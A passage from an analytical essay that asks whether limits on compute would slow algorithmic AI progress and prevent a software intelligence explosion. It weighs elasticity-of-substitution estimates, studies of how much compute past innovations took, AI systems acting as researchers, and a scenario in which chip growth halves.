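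If gains from chip design slowed, finer process nodes would account for a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose throughput per chip grows by a factor of 1.41 per year, with finer nodes contributing a factor of 1.16 and better design the rest. If the design gain then halves on a log scale, throughput grows by a factor of only 1.28 per year. The process share rises from 43% to 60%, although nodes contribute no more than before.

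### Researchers and experiments

Could algorithms keep improving if hardware stopped growing? Gwern's objection, described earlier, was that researchers need computation to discover better algorithms. Economists express this with a *research production function*, a formula for how much progress researchers and computation produce together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

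rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computation available for experiments, L is the researchers' labour, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

F combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort. How well one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computation per researcher. With equal weights on the two inputs, F is:

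F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, F is the square root of K × L. Suppose computation stays fixed while the amount of research labour grows. Research effort then rises by these factors:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
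| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2, a lab that has 100 times as many researchers but the same compute gets 30 times as much research done, because the researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. Research output barely doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, because most of the researchers are waiting for chips. If ideas also get harder to find, progress at this lower elasticity must eventually slow down no matter how many researchers the lab adds.

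"Labour" can include AI systems that do researchers' work. Much of the literature therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve algorithms, which yield more or better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules this out unless ideas get easier to find (φ above 1), which they consider fairly implausible.

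### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computation and staff between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computation with the number of experiments a lab could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Researchers may need experiments of that size, which become more expensive as models grow, even if each operation becomes cheaper. With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

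Neither result is reliable. The four labs provide only 27 yearly observations, and they don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute. This keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second estimate can't measure how labs respond to having more or fewer of them. The assumption may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

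The first estimate avoids some of these problems but assumes that raw computation is the right input. If it were, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

### The compute behind past discoveries

Peter Barnett of MIRI looked for more direct evidence in the papers that introduced new methods. His *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations in the published experiments and the peak throughput of the hardware.

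About half of the innovations needed no more operations than the training of GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A quarter of the innovations took hardly any operations, because they run the same calculation more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across chips, was tested on hardware with a peak of 50,000 trillion operations per second, about six times that of eight H100s.

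However, the compute used to develop innovations is rising. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, it grew 2.53 times per year (95% interval: 1.86–3.38). Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3 times per year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Researchers may not need that much, though, and may just run larger experiments when they have more chips.

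Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scales, so each innovation took more compute than they show. His count also gives a small refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Josephson looks at the size of the gains and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He puts the gains from compute-dependent innovations at 10 to 50 times or more, and guesses that these innovations account for about 99% of all algorithmic gains. Nearly all the examples he found were the Transformer and its derivatives. In his view, labs need a lot of compute to discover and test such innovations, so export controls will slow algorithmic progress even if they don't stop it.

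The history of the Transformer supports only part of Josephson's argument. According to Barnett, the original paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight P100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA chip. Together, the eight GPUs had a small fraction of the peak performance of one H100. The controlled experiments showed that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, but its inventors didn't need a large cluster to invent the architecture. A freeze on hardware might therefore do more to reduce the benefit of such discoveries than to prevent them.

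### The case against a compute bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that an elasticity of 0.7, which economists measured in US manufacturing, would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that this elasticity would limit software progress to about 6 times its current speed, no matter how many researchers a lab had or how intelligent they were. Economic estimates in general imply limits of 2 to 100 times the current speed.

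Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and doubts even one below 30. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory can't save on machinery in comparable ways, so he doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of compute would matter little until research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

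He also points out that the economic studies cover changes of about a factor of 2 in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. The studies count additional workers but not more capable ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

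One objection is that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number if the frontier advances just as fast. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Josephson calls this a fair point but notes that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which a leading lab would consider small, uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. The record therefore suggests that labs can make algorithmic progress with fewer frontier-sized experiments, but it doesn't show that they can do so without growth in compute, because their compute has always kept growing.

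Ho raises a different objection in Epoch AI's review of software progress. Existing models of research attribute past software gains to researchers and their experiments. If some of those gains instead came from training familiar architectures at larger scales, the models overstate what research can achieve on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts much of this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, and that this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion.

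Data gains may depend less on compute. Ho suggests that developers might keep improving models by building better training problems, even without larger runs. Davidson expects this to become harder once the data is better than anything human experts can produce, because AI systems would then have to use compute to create better examples themselves. He thinks such data problems would probably at most double the time an explosion takes.

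Davidson and Ho differ more in their arguments than in their forecasts. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would, in less than a year, deliver a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about 15% for a gain of that size.

### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems already made research much faster, software might keep improving with little growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large this speedup would have to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as described earlier, puts models on a single scale. With software improving threefold per year, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

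Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with early 2025, when the benefit was unclear and the best Claude model scored 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

The threshold depends heavily on the rate of past software progress. If software improved tenfold per year, as Ho guesses, and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so even 9% would be enough. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that this rate matters most. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments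 and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion.

AI systems that do research also need chips. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that goes to running AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. AI systems also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the NanoGPT training program. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

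### If chip growth halves

A simple scenario shows how much the elasticity matters for training speed. Suppose that from 2026 to 2030, the peak throughput of training clusters grows at half its past rate on a log scale, by a factor of 1.55 per year instead of 2.4. The number of chips grows more slowly, while finer nodes still contribute the factor of 1.8 calculated above. Software has so far improved threefold per year. The scenario follows Cunningham and colleagues in assuming that the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each tripled per year. In the scenario, growth in compute for experiments also halves on a log scale, to a factor of 1.73 per year.

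If software progress depends only on time, it continues at 3 times per year. If it depends on research effort, its rate varies with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the compute used for experiments. At an elasticity of 0, effort can grow only as fast as experiment compute, so software progress slows to 1.73 times per year. At an elasticity of 1, with researchers and compute weighted equally, it slows to 2.28 times per year. Above 1, effort eventually grows as fast as the number of researchers, and software progress returns to 3 times per year.

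The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 90 days of training in 2026, assuming constant utilisation:

| Assumption | Speed-up by 2030 | Training time in 2030 | Process gain's log share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip growth doesn't slow | 2,690 | 48 minutes | 7% |
| Chip growth halves, software depends on time | 470 | 4.6 hours | 10% |
| Chip growth halves, elasticity of 1 | 160 | 14 hours | 12% |
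| Chip growth halves, elasticity of 0 | 52 | 42 hours | 15% |

So the same shortage of chips leaves training 9 times slower if software depends entirely on compute than if it depends only on time. If software had been improving tenfold per year, the difference would be a factor of 100. In both cases the calculation overstates how much progress would slow by 2030, because the lower rates of software progress apply only in the long run. Labs would still have more researchers and compute each year than the year before, so software progress would slow gradually.

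The scenario also leaves out scale-dependent gains, which could limit the most capable models even if researchers kept finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first formula, but in the second they help only until A reaches T, after which further progress requires larger training runs. The second formula is deliberately extreme. Labs may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have enough chips. If chips stayed scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. Data from a period of rapid compute growth can't show how many they would find.
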